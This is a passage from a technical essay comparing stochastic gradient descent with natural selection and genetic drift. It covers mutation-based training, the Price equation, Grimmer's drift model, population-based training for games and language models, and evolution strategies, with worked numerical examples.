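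average step = −(βs²/2)L′

This is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of βs²/2. The whole process approximately follows

dθ = −(βs²/2)∇L dt + s dW

With β = 10, s = 0.01 and L′ = 1, the average step is 0.0005 to the left and a typical mutation is 20 times as large, so a single step is almost all noise. But the average movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. After 400 steps, each is about 0.2.

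The match is exact only as the mutations shrink to nothing. Whitelam and colleagues tested the match with finite mutations on a network with 7,489 parameters, accepting only mutations that did not raise the loss. Under this stricter rule, the average step follows the gradient's direction but not its size. The average of many runs was nearly identical to the network that gradient descent produced. In a noisier test on a smaller network, single runs looked little like gradient descent, though the average of 1,000 runs came close. Such averages can mislead, because the average slope over many runs equals the slope at their average position only if the runs stay close together or the loss is quadratic.

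This program is more plausibly a case of selection than SGD is. It generates mutations without using the loss, then discards some of them because of their effects. As Whitelam and colleagues point out, it doesn't need a population. But it matches gradient descent with white noise, which is equally strong everywhere and in every direction, whereas the strength of minibatch noise varies with the parameters and the direction.

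Changing the mutation size also has a different effect from changing the learning rate. In the long run, the mutation program settles into the Gibbs distribution with temperature 1/β whatever the size of the mutations, so smaller mutations slow the search without changing the final spread. In the simple model of SGD, the temperature is ησ²/(2B), so a smaller learning rate η narrows the final spread.

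### Adding reproduction

In a version of the model closer to biology, a parent has two offspring, an exact clone and a mutant, and one of them becomes the next parent. The mutant's chance of becoming the next parent depends only on how much fitter it is than the clone. This version also assumes that mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, and that the fitness of each genome never changes.

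Every possible mutation then has a mirror image that goes equally far uphill but the opposite way sideways. The two are equally fit, to a first approximation, and so equally likely to succeed. Their sideways parts cancel, so the average successful step points straight up the fitness gradient. If fitness is the negative of the loss, this is the direction of gradient descent. The shared direction does not by itself establish that natural selection under these assumptions is SGD.

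The noise in SGD does not support that conclusion, because it comes from examples and this model has none. Suppose a network has two parameters, and every example's gradient for the second is twice its gradient for the first. A batch that overestimates the first gradient by 1.5 then overestimates the second by 3, and the second error is always twice the first. Mutations that are equally likely in all directions have no such correlation.

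Drawing the mutations from a differently shaped distribution does not fully fix this. Whitelam and colleagues consider mutations with a separate variance for each parameter, which makes each parameter's learning rate proportional to its variance. Changing the shape of the noise therefore also changes the direction of descent. In SGD, by contrast, the average step from a given θ is −ηg, whatever the shape of the noise.

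The other assumptions matter too. A large population is spread over many points, and where the landscape has more than one upward slope, different parts of the population may climb different slopes. The population would then resemble many training runs more than a single run. Interbreeding can hold a population together, but SGD has no equivalent. In nature, organisms also change one another's fitness, whereas the training loss in ordinary SGD is a fixed function of θ.

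### One law for both processes

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, offers a much more general bridge:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, and the metric M rescales it. The bias b covers influences such as momentum, and ξ is noise with mean zero.

Frank starts from the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to changes in the frequencies of the types and a part due to changes in the types themselves. If half a population has θ = 1 and relative fitness 0.8, and the other half has θ = 3 and relative fitness 1.2, their shares in the next generation are 0.4 and 0.6, so the average θ rises from 2 to 2.2. The variance of θ, M, is 1, and fitness rises by f = 0.2 per unit of θ, so Mf = 0.2, which is the whole change.

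SGD fits the same formula. For the batch with gradients 4 and 1, M is the learning rate, 0.1, and f is −1, because performance is the negative of the loss. Their product is −0.1, and adding the noise term ξ, −0.15, gives the actual step, −0.25.

But M has a different source in each case. In the population, it is the variance among existing individuals, so if they were all alike, M would be zero and selection could change nothing. An SGD run has only one network and therefore no variance, but the network still changes because a programmer has chosen a learning rate. Frank connects the two cases by concentrating the population around a single point and then replacing the variance with other quantities. He justifies this on the grounds that the terms of the law are enough to calculate the update, whatever their source. The arithmetic is correct, but whether SGD is a kind of selection depends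 on where the terms come from.

The law doesn't separate selection from luck either. The Price equation calculates fitness from the number of offspring individuals actually left, so if those with θ = 3 had left more only because lightning struck the others, the result would still be 0.2. Frank adds ξ as a further term and does not derive it from chance in births and deaths.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, similarly criticizes the law as "taxonomic rather than generative". It can sort an algorithm's parts under four headings, but it can't identify what kind of reproduction or fitness landscape would produce that algorithm. Grimmer, who derives gradient methods from a model of asexual populations, also objects to the acceptance rule in Whitelam and colleagues' program because the rule comes from physics rather than population genetics.

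Frank would probably accept much of this, having written that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis" and that it begins as a notational partition of change. The law also covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps and needs no randomness. If fitting the law made a process a case of selection, both of these would be cases of selection.

### What a shared equation shows

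Some results do carry over, because two processes that follow the same diffusion equation have the same chance of ending in each basin and take equally long to leave it. Whitelam and colleagues infer that networks from the two kinds of training will also generalise equally well, which follows to the extent that the match is close. Results that depend on the structure of minibatch noise do not carry over, since a network cannot settle where the noise is weak if the noise is equally strong everywhere.

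Two processes can fit the same equation without having the same cause. The Gibbs formula, for example, describes both gas molecules and idealised training runs, though gas molecules do not learn. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, values the Price equation as a general theory of selection but warns that its simplicity and generality have led to misunderstandings about what it means. The equation alone does not justify a causal reading. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* recounts how Otsuka and Okasha gave it one by using Judea Pearl's methods for counterfactuals, which are used to work out what would happen if someone changed one variable and left the others alone.

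The answer to that question differs between the mutation program and SGD, even where their equations look alike. Setting the mutation size s to zero removes the noise, but it also reduces the learning rate βs²/2 to zero, so the program stops learning. In SGD, using all the data at every step removes the noise without stopping the descent.

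## Genetic drift, and whether minibatch noise is a case of it

Biologists explain some evolutionary change without selection. The shells of the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* can be yellow, pink or brown, and the most common colour differs from one colony to the next. Predators may have eaten the snails that stood out against the local background. Or a colony may be mostly yellow because the few snails that founded it happened to be mostly yellow, which would be genetic drift. If minibatch noise is a kind of drift, some of what biologists know about drift should also hold for training.

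### What counts as drift

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* explains that philosophers of biology define drift either by the process that produces it or by its outcome. John Beatty defined it in 1984 as indiscriminate sampling, in which some organisms become parents and others don't, without regard to their physical differences. Selection is then discriminate sampling, in which those differences matter. Roberta Millstein restated this in causal terms, defining drift as a process in which heritable physical differences between organisms are causally irrelevant to how many offspring they leave, and selection as one in which those differences are causally relevant.

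Robert Brandon includes the outcome in his definition of drift, which is "any deviation from the expected levels of reproduction due to sampling error". If camouflaged snails happen to leave fewer offspring than conspicuous ones, Brandon counts this as drift. Millstein counts it as an unlikely result of selection, provided the camouflage affected which snails survived. Some philosophers define drift by outcome alone, as any departure from the outcome expected from fitness.

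Jeler (2024), in *Two kinds of drift?*, argues that both sides may be right about different cases. In what Jeler calls circumstantial drift, individuals leave different numbers of offspring because of circumstances unrelated to their inherited traits. The example is a line of pack horses on a mountain path, half of which die in rockfalls that no horse could avoid. If the horses are of two equally common types, Jeler puts the chance that all the dead belong to one particular type at 1/4 with four horses and 1/16 with eight. (This treats the deaths as independent. Since no horse dies twice, the chances are really 1/6 and 1/70.)

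In probabilistic drift, the effects of an inherited trait are themselves probabilistic. Suppose an individual of type A leaves five offspring with probability 0.75, and each smaller number, including zero, with probability 0.05. Type B most often leaves two. The expected numbers are 4.25 and 2.15, so A should spread. But a lone A has a 1 in 20 chance of leaving no offspring, even in the same surroundings as everyone else. With three As, the chance that none leaves offspring is 1 in 8,000. This kind of drift comes entirely from the process that makes A fitter.

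### The case for the analogy

Drift and minibatch noise can follow the same sampling formula. Suppose n snails, drawn at random from a population of N, found a new colony, and a fraction p of the population is yellow. The expected fraction of yellow founders is also p, so the error averages zero. Its variance is

(p(1 − p)/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

This sampling error has the same formula as minibatch noise, with the number of founders in place of the batch size and p(1 − p) in place of the variance of the examples' gradients. If half of a very large population is yellow, the standard deviation of the yellow share among the founders is 16 percentage points for 10 founders and 1.6 for 1,000. If every snail moves to the new colony, there is no error, just as a full batch has no noise.

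Maxime Lamotte used this dependence on size as evidence in 1959. He studied more than 900 snail populations and found more variation among small populations than among large ones. He concluded that drift had played a substantial part, but accepted that camouflage mattered too.

The analogy also covers where populations end up in the long run. *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) drew a precise mathematical analogy between certain models of evolution and thermodynamic systems. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* explains that population size corresponds to inverse temperature, so a large population behaves like a cold system, and that energy corresponds to minus the logarithm of fitness. The result holds when mutations are so rare that the population nearly always consists of a single type.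 Such a population occupies one point in the space of genotypes at a time, much as an SGD run occupies one point in parameter space.

*Mount Fuji's stubby peak* gives the formula for the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model in which each generation is a random sample of the previous one's offspring. In the long run, the probability of finding the population at genotype x is

p(x) ∝ exp(2Nₑf(x))

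Here f is log fitness, and Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. If one genotype's log fitness is 0.01 higher than another's, the population is 1.2 times as likely to be at the fitter genotype as at the other when Nₑ is 10, 7.4 times as likely when Nₑ is 100, and about 500 million times as likely when Nₑ is 1,000.

The simple model of SGD gives exp(−2BL/(ησ²)). If the loss L is the negative of log fitness, the two formulas match when Nₑ = B/(ησ²), so a larger batch has the same effect as a larger population. The factor of 2 in the biological formula depends on the population model. For the Moran process, in which one individual dies at a time and another's offspring replaces it, *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* gives an exponent of N − 1 or N − 2, depending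 on whether the birth or the death comes first.

Jessica Pfeifer's account of drift also fits the analogy. She attributes drift to the distribution of whatever factors a description of selection ignores. A theorist who describes training by the loss on all the data ignores which examples are in each batch, and the variation in those examples produces the noise.

### Sampling organisms and sampling data

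Genetic drift involves sampling the things that evolve, whereas a minibatch is a sample of the data used to evaluate one network. The program draws examples indiscriminately, ignoring their content, but it isn't choosing among networks, and the batch's effect depends on the network's parameters. In the four-example network, the batch with gradients 4 and 1 lowers θ because a lower θ would do better on both examples. The batch with gradients −1 and 0 raises θ because a higher θ would do better on the first example and, to a first approximation, no worse on the second.

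Minibatch noise looks more like fluctuating selection than drift. Suppose yellow snails survive better in dry years and brown ones in wet years. The weather varies by chance, but within each year colour affects survival. On Millstein's definition this is selection, even if the frequencies of the two colours change as erratically as they would under drift.

Sewall Wright, who did much to develop the theory of drift, at one time counted fluctuations in selection as drift. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A. J. Cain and J. D. Currey objected in 1963 that this lumped together processes with different biological significance. They proposed the narrower term "sampling drift", which Wright later adopted. Minibatch noise fits Wright's earlier usage much better than his later one.

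One can often tell the two apart by changing the number of individuals. Suppose a thousand copies of the four-example network start at θ = 2. If they all train on the batch with gradients 4 and 1, they all move to 1.75, and adding more copies doesn't reduce the error in their average. This is like a drought that affects every snail. If each copy draws its own batch, which is more like individual luck, the errors mostly cancel, and the average lands at 1.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.003.

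R. A. Fisher and E. B. Ford used a similar test in 1947. They studied the scarlet tiger moth because its populations were small, which should have favoured drift. They argued that gene frequencies changed too much from year to year for drift to explain, and changed as much in large populations as in small ones. Wright replied that ruling out drift would not prove selection. He also pointed out that they had no population counts for the years with significant changes, when numbers might have been very low.

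An ordinary SGD run trains only one network, so the distinction between shared and separate batches doesn't apply. Neither of Jeler's two kinds of drift fits such a run. Circumstantial drift requires at least two individuals whose circumstances differ. Probabilistic drift requires different outcomes under identical conditions, but two identical networks that train on the same batch take the same step, apart from rounding. Brandon's definition doesn't fit easily either, because it concerns levels of reproduction and the network doesn't reproduce. If any departure from an expected value counts as drift, then minibatch noise is drift, but so is fluctuating selection.

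The thermodynamic analogy has the same problem. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* objects that equating population size with inverse temperature is less well justified than the rest of Sella and Hirsh's analogy. The constant that relates them can be set to 1 only if the environment stays fixed. The randomness in Sella and Hirsh's models comes from a limited number of organisms in a constant environment, whereas in SGD it comes from the changing batches, which are the network's environment. The two can still have the same long-run distribution.

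### When the noise disappears

If a network fits every training example perfectly, no example's loss can fall any further, so every example's gradient is zero. All minibatches then give the same gradient, and SGD stops. (With the loss function that classifiers usually use, the fit is never quite perfect, so the noise can become very small but doesn't vanish.)

Drift can stop too, because it needs heritable variation. Once all the snails are the same colour, p is 0 or 1 and the variance p(1 − p)/n is zero. The remaining colour may not be the better one, since chance can easily eliminate the better one in a small population. Minibatch noise vanishes only where all the examples' gradients agree, for example when the network fits every example perfectly. Mutation can also restart drift by producing a new colour, whereas drawing more batches can't move a network that already has a perfect fit.

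Fluctuating selection is a closer parallel to minibatch noise than genetic drift is. If a population's genotype were the best possible in both dry and wet years, a small change to it would bring no advantage in either, so changes in the weather would no longer push the population in any direction.

### Adding drift to SGD

Grimmer's derivation of gradient methods from population genetics keeps drift separate from changes in the environment. It starts with an asexual population so large that luck in individual births and deaths averages out. In each generation, every type multiplies in proportion to its fitness, and mutation spreads the offspring around their parents with variance μ². Fitness doesn't depend on how common the other types are, and asexual organisms don't interbreed. A modeller can therefore divide the population into groups, follow each one separately and then combine them,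 weighting each by how much it has grown.

In one group, the genotypes have a Gaussian distribution with mean θₜ and variance σₜ² (no longer the variance of the examples' gradients). If the variance is small, selection moves the mean by σₜ² times the slope of log fitness, so the variance acts as a learning rate. A group descended from a single individual starts with no variance, so selection can't move it at first. Mutation raises the variance to μ² after one generation and to about 2μ² after two, so the group climbs faster and faster.

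Eventually the group becomes too spread out for this approximation. The modeller then divides it into narrower groups and picks one at random to follow. Suppose the original group has a variance of 5 and each narrower group a variance of 3. The means of the narrower groups must then have a variance of 2, because the variance within groups and the variance between them add up to the total. Picking a group at random therefore shifts the mean by a random amount, and Grimmer identifies this shift with genetic drift.

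If each such step narrows the variance by wₜ², the drift also has variance wₜ². One generation then follows two equations, in which F is fitness and ξₜ is the drift:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + σₜ²∇log F(θₜ) + ξₜ

σₜ₊₁² = σₜ² + μ² − wₜ²

Rearranging the equation for the variance gives what Grimmer calls the noise relation:

wₜ² = μ² − (σₜ₊₁² − σₜ²)

With a constant learning rate, the drift variance wₜ² equals μ². Lowering the learning rate requires more drift, and raising it requires less. Since wₜ² can't be negative, the learning rate can't rise by more than μ² per generation. This limits warm-up, the common practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training.

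Grimmer works this out for a classical schedule in which the learning rate is c/t. It falls by c/t − c/(t + 1) = c/(t² + t) at each step, so

wₜ² = μ² + c/(t² + t)

With c = 0.1 and μ² = 0.0001, for example:

| Generation t | Learning rate | Drift due to narrowing (variance) | Total drift (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0501 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00091 | 0.00101 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |
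| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 |

The variance that minibatch noise adds to an SGD step is proportional to η²/B, so under this schedule it falls toward zero as 1/t², whereas the variance from drift levels off at μ². If log fitness is −½hθ², Grimmer's equations imply that the variance of the lineage's position after many generations is about μ²t/(1 + 2ch). The lineage therefore wanders further and further from the peak, while SGD on the corresponding quadratic loss settles at the minimum.

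In Grimmer's model, minibatch noise enters through the fitness function F, which may change from one generation to the next. Grimmer's example is a species of bird whose successive generations hatch in a desert, a swamp or a city and face different predators. These changes in F make the gradient stochastic, and the drift ξ is added separately.

Grimmer says that SGD becomes a faithful simulation of evolution once the right noise is added, but he means the added term ξ, not minibatch noise. Ordinary SGD has no ξ, so wₜ² is zero. With a constant learning rate, the noise relation then holds only if there are no mutations, and with a falling learning rate it can't hold.

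### A maze that drift may or may not solve

Wright and Fisher disagreed about how much drift matters in evolution. Wright thought selection alone would leave a population stuck on a local fitness peak or a plateau. In his theory, small, partly isolated groups drift across areas of lower fitness, selection moves some up new peaks, and migrants from the fittest groups then spread their genes to the rest. Fisher thought most evolution happened through selection in large populations, where drift has little effect.

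Grimmer argues that for asexual populations the two views are formally equivalent, and illustrates this with a maze. Fitness is the same everywhere in the corridors, drops to zero at the walls, and is higher beyond a single exit. The population starts in a remote corner. A lineage much narrower than the corridor contains no fitness differences, so only drift can move it, and almost every lineage eventually wanders out. The population as a whole gets out without drift, because mutation spreads it steadily along the corridors while selection removes the mutants that hit the walls. The time this takes depends only on the starting point and the mutation rate.

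According to Grimmer, drift at the level of the lineage helped the first individual to escape, but at the level of the population it did not. Every possible pattern of mutations occurs in some lineage, so someone who asks why their lineage drifted in one direction is asking why they belong to that lineage and not another. On this view, lineages are real groups of organisms, but the modeller chooses how to divide the population into them, and that choice determines how much drift there is.

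This argument doesn't work for an SGD run, which has only one lineage and so no larger population in which the luck cancels out. Running the program with many seeds would produce more lineages, but SGD runs are not weighted by accumulated fitness, as lineages are in Grimmer's method. Under that weighting, a lineage with an average fitness of 1.01 counts about 21,000 times as much after 1,000 generations as one with a fitness of 1.

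In Grimmer's most extreme case, the modeller follows a single individual in each generation. Every lineage is then an unbiased random walk and all the selection is in the weights, so a training run that behaved like one of these lineages would learn nothing.

Minibatch noise would not cancel even if every lineage were present and correctly weighted. In Grimmer's model, all the lineages in a generation face the same environment, so the environment's random changes remain in the equation for the whole population. His claim that drift is bookkeeping therefore does not apply to the part of the model that corresponds to minibatch noise. The claim also concerns an idealised population of unlimited size. As Grimmer says, biologists usually regard drift in finite populations as real sampling error, though philosophers dispute whether it is a cause.

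Grimmer also proposes a test of whether a trait needed drift to evolve. The modeller reruns the simulation, always following the most common group (the mode) instead of a random one. This narrows the variance by the same amount without shifting the mean, so there is no drift. In the maze, a lineage followed this way never moves. If lineages reliably develop a trait under the modal rule, selection is enough to explain it. If the trait appears only under the random rule, drift was essential.

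Applied to SGD, this test would compare training with and without the added noise ξ, using minibatches both times. It would measure the effect of the added drift, not of minibatch noise. Testing minibatch noise would require replacing every minibatch gradient with the full gradient. Either test can show that a trait doesn't need noise, but not that noise played no part in a particular run, since the same trait may arise with or without it.

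### Flatness without drift

Biology has a counterpart to the idea that noisy training favours flat minima, but it depends more on mutation than on drift. Grimmer cites 2001 work by Wilke and colleagues on digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. At high mutation rates, populations evolved robustness to mutation rather than the highest fitness, an effect called "survival of the flattest".

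For example, suppose unmutated organisms of type A leave 2 offspring each and those of type B leave 1.5, and a fraction m of all offspring mutate. If every mutation kills an A but none harms a B, each A leaves 2(1 − m) surviving offspring and each B still leaves 1.5. A wins if m is below 0.25, and B wins if it is above. This would happen even in a population too large for drift to matter, because it results from selection among each type's mutants. SGD has no such population of mutants, so if its noise favours flat minima, it must do so in some other way.

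Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, connect evolution and SGD through a simple search algorithm. It separately tries N random changes to the parameters, each up to a maximum size, and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss. They prove that as N grows and the maximum size shrinks, the expected distance between the result and an SGD step goes to zero, provided the loss is smooth and the gradient isn't zero.

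The theorem compares the two methods on the same minibatch, so minibatch noise affects both in the same way. The finite number of trials adds a further error, which Kucharavy and colleagues relate to drift. This error can be large. With three parameters, a quarter of all random directions lie within 60 degrees of the gradient, but by their formula only about one in 20 million does with 100 parameters. For a network with thousands of parameters, any practical number of trials will produce a step that is mostly perpendicular to the gradient.

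Kucharavy and colleagues also use results from population genetics to suggest that flatness has more to do with redundancy in how a network recognises features than with how well it generalises. They expect the biological model to apply best when the search starts from a network that already performs well, as in fine-tuning. They tested their ideas on recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, a much easier task than those people now use large networks for.

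Redundancy could produce flatness. Suppose one network recognises a pen stroke with a single detector, and another averages the outputs of ten copies of that detector. If small random changes to the parameters add an independent error of variance 1 to each detector's output, the error in the network's output has variance 1 in the first network and 0.1 in the second. The second network is therefore at a flatter minimum. But without these changes both networks compute the same function, so they do equally well on new digits.

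## Selection and drift in population-based training

Some training methods keep a population of networks and replace the worse ones with copies of the better ones. The best known is population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Its main purpose is to tune hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a researcher normally chooses before training starts.

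### How PBT copies networks

Each network trains separately by gradient descent, with its own starting parameters and settings. From time to time, the program evaluates each network and compares its score with the others'. In truncation selection, one version of the method, a network in the bottom 20% receives the parameters and settings of a random network from the top 20%. The program then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues. The networks aren't synchronized, so there are no strict generations, but the calculations below assume that the program compares all of them at once.

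PBT meets Lewontin's conditions. The networks differ, the better ones leave more copies, and each copy performs like its parent because it starts with its parent's parameters. "Selection" and "drift" therefore apply literally to PBT.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate population-based training with two networks, each with two parameters that start at 0.9. The score is 1.2 − θ₁² − θ₂², but training improves only θ₁ in one network and only θ₂ in the other. Trained separately, each ends with a score of about 0.4. If the weaker network copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes its direction of training, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain comes from the copying. The gradients in this example are exact, so selection among runs can work without gradient noise.

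In one of the main experiments, 40 networks learned to play 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional games. The best network averaged 106% of human performance with PBT. Without it, the best of 40 networks with random settings averaged 93%. Jaderberg and colleagues also varied the population size on four Atari games. With 10 networks, PBT scored slightly lower on Ms. Pac-Man than separate training did (5,509 points against 5,635), but with 80 it scored much higher (9,001 against 6,506). They explain that PBT is greedy, so a small population can lose its diversity and get stuck.

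### PBT for language models

PBT has had little use in the later stages of language-model training, according to Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They tried it on reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Eight copies of a model with 4 billion parameters trained for 66 hours each, either separately or with PBT. These are the percentages of test tasks they got right near the end of training, where "best" means the network with the highest validation score:

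| Tasks | Separate, average | PBT, average | Separate, best | PBT, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (logic puzzles) | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron (mathematics, science, programming and others) | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

The averages slightly overstate PBT's benefit, because overwriting the worst networks raises the average even if the best network doesn't improve. For someone who needs only one model, comparing the best networks matters more. In that comparison, PBT made almost no difference on Enigmata and did worse on the AppWorld challenge tasks, though it clearly helped on the other two.

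Xu and colleagues also tested copying and mutation (changing the settings) each on its own. When they started Enigmata training with poor settings, separate runs averaged 40.9%, copying alone 70.1%, and copying with mutation 76.4%. With well-tuned settings, copying alone did as well as both together. On Nemotron, mutation alone reached only 52.2%, compared with 60.6% for both.

The eight networks in a PBT run share ancestors, so they are not independent results. With a larger model on Nemotron, the standard deviation between networks was 3.4 percentage points for separate runs and 0.6 for PBT. The 0.6 figure is little help in estimating how much the result would change if someone repeated the whole experiment. Xu and colleagues repeated the smaller model's Nemotron experiment once and got 59.8%.

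### Choosing by a noisy score

PBT copies the networks that score well, which are not always the ones that are better. Suppose two networks have true scores of 80.0 and 80.5, and each measurement has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the measured scores then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The worse network ranks higher with probability

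Φ(−0.5/1.41) ≈ 0.36

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.25, the probability falls to about 8%. That takes 16 times as many test questions. For accuracies near 80%, it means going from about 1,600 questions to about 25,600.

Evaluations during training are usually much smaller. For Enigmata, Xu and colleagues had the model answer each of 229 puzzles twice. At an accuracy of 78%, randomness in the answers could give this score a standard error of up to 1.9 points.

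They therefore made replacement difficult. A network is replaced only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by more than the standard deviation of the scores and by more than 5% of the best score, which is 4 points when scores are near 80. In the example with an error of 1, the better network then overwrites the worse one about 0.7% of the time, and the worse overwrites the better about 0.07% of the time. That is about nine correct replacements for every mistaken one, compared with fewer than two if the higher score always wins. But the program hardly ever acts on a real difference of half a point.

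Another part of their rule works against this caution by also letting the program copy an earlier saved version of a network if that version's score was at least as high as the current best. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. It stays on record, so the program may keep copying an ordinary network until a current one beats that score.

### Drift among twenty networks

If all the networks are equally good, luck alone decides which ones leave copies. In the Wright–Fisher model, every member of the next generation copies a random member of the current one. With 20 networks, any two in the new generation have the same parent with probability 1/20. The chance that two randomly chosen networks descend from different original networks therefore falls by 5% per generation. After 20 generations it is

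(1 − 1/20)²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the population loses almost two thirds of its diversity, on average, although no network is better than any other.

Truncation selection loses diversity more slowly than this when the scores are pure noise. In each round, the program overwrites 4 of the 20 networks, and the 12 in the middle carry on. Two networks then have the same parent with probability 11/380, or about 2.9%, and 56% of the diversity remains after 20 rounds. Diversity falls much faster when the scores are accurate. If the ranking never changed, four of the original networks would disappear in each round, and after four rounds every network would descend from the original top four.

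Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments and found that, in each, all the final networks descended from a single original one. That alone is not evidence of selection. In one of these experiments, 45 image generators trained for a million steps and could be replaced every 5,000 steps, which made about 200 rounds. If the scores had been pure noise, the whole population would still have descended from a single original network after about 150 rounds on average.

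A real advantage changes these odds less than one might expect. Suppose one network in a Wright–Fisher population of N leaves 1 + s times as many copies as each of the others, on average, and its descendants inherit this advantage. Motoo Kimura's formula gives the approximate probability that its descendants eventually take over the whole population, which biologists call fixation:

P = (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns))

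For N = 20, this gives:

| Advantage s | Probability of fixation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.18 |

Even a network with a 10% advantage will probably end up with no descendants. Similarly, Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, report that a variant with a 1% advantage in the Moran model has a 99% chance of dying out. They conclude that optimisation programs should make selection at least partly deterministic to avoid wasting computation.

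In Kimura's formula, s is an advantage in the number of copies, whereas PBT ranks networks by score. If the scores are exact, a network that leads by a hundredth of a point is as safe from being overwritten as one that leads by ten points, because the program never overwrites a network in the top 20%. If the scores are pure noise, the best of 20 networks has the same 5% chance of ranking first as any other. How much a real difference affects which networks are copied therefore depends on how accurately the program measures it, as well as on the population size.

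PBT also differs from both biological models because a copy inherits everything its parent has learned. The networks keep learning between rounds, so a network's advantage can change from one round to the next. The program may overwrite a network that learns slowly at first but would have ended up the best. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) tries to reduce this bias toward short-term gains, called greediness, and links it to how often the program copies networks.

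*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical theory of PBT in which gradient training is fast and selection and mutation are slower. The theory describes the limit of an infinitely large population, where the randomness in which networks get copied averages out, so it is a poor guide to drift among 8 or 20 networks.

### Noise within runs and noise between them

In PBT, minibatch noise changes a network's parameters, and the network's copies inherit the change. Evaluation error and the random choice among the top 20% only affect which network the program copies.

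Minibatch noise supplies variation, somewhat as mutation does, while luck in the choice between networks produces drift in Brandon's sense. A lucky order of training examples may make one network truly better than another, but if the program then copies it because it performs better, that is still selection. Jaderberg and colleagues describe something like this in their games, where some networks happened to explore useful parts of the environment and PBT quickly spread what they had learned.

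An experimenter can change minibatch noise and evaluation error independently. Evaluating on more questions reduces drift without changing any gradients, and full-batch training removes minibatch noise but leaves evaluation error.

PBT can also change the amount of noise within runs if batch size is one of the settings it adjusts. In their Enigmata run, Xu and colleagues found that the population tended towards large steps and noisy gradients early on, and towards more precise gradients later. They explain this pattern by the fact that noisy gradients take less computation, so a network can make more updates per hour. The pattern therefore may not be evidence that the noise itself is useful early in training.

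### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) also use many copies of a network, but in a different way. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters by this method. At each step, their program makes N copies of the model, adds Gaussian noise of size σ to every parameter of each copy, and measures the reward each copy earns. It then standardises the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and updates the original model:

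θ′ = θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i before scaling by σ, Zᵢ is its standardised reward, and α is the learning rate.

Suppose a network has one parameter, θ = 2, with σ = 0.2 and α = 0.1. Two copies have ε = 1 and ε = −0.5, so their parameters are 2.2 and 1.9. If their rewards are 5 and 3, their standardised rewards are 1 and −1. The update is 0.1 × (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.075, and the new θ is 2.075.

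Neither copy was at 2.075, and the program discards both. The worse copy also contributed to the update, because the drop in reward from moving left counts in favour of moving right. In PBT, by contrast, a losing network contributes nothing. Otwinowski and LaMont observe that such methods don't apply selection or mutation to individuals in a population. An ES run has a single lineage, like an SGD run. But ES needs noise, as does Whitelam and colleagues' mutation program, because without it the copies would be identical, earn the same reward and give no direction for the update.

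Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies, whereas earlier work with ES had used 10,000 or more for much smaller models. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value, ES raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best result with reinforcement learning was 32.5%. Qiu and colleagues had each copy always choose its most likely next word, so that differences in reward came from the parameters and not from chance in generating the answers.

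ES had a much smaller advantage over reinforcement learning in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), which used a newer model with 4 billion parameters. After 100 steps, ES reached 75.1% on Countdown, compared with 74.5% for GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question.

Perturbing billions of parameters separately for every copy takes a lot of computation. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that builds the noise for each parameter matrix by multiplying two much smaller random matrices. With the smallest such matrices, the noise for a 4,096 by 4,096 parameter matrix takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each copy then explores only a very restricted kind of change, but the sum over many copies isn't restricted in this way. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL,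 Unrolled*, calculate that at this width the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance, if the reward is roughly linear over the range of the noise.

### Random movement in evolution strategies

Most directions in a large model's parameter space have little effect on any one task. In such a direction, the reward is unrelated to the noise, so the update is just a random average. The squares of the standardised rewards add up to N, which gives the update a variance of α²/N in each direction. Over d directions and T steps, the expected squared distance from the start is therefore

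α²dT/N

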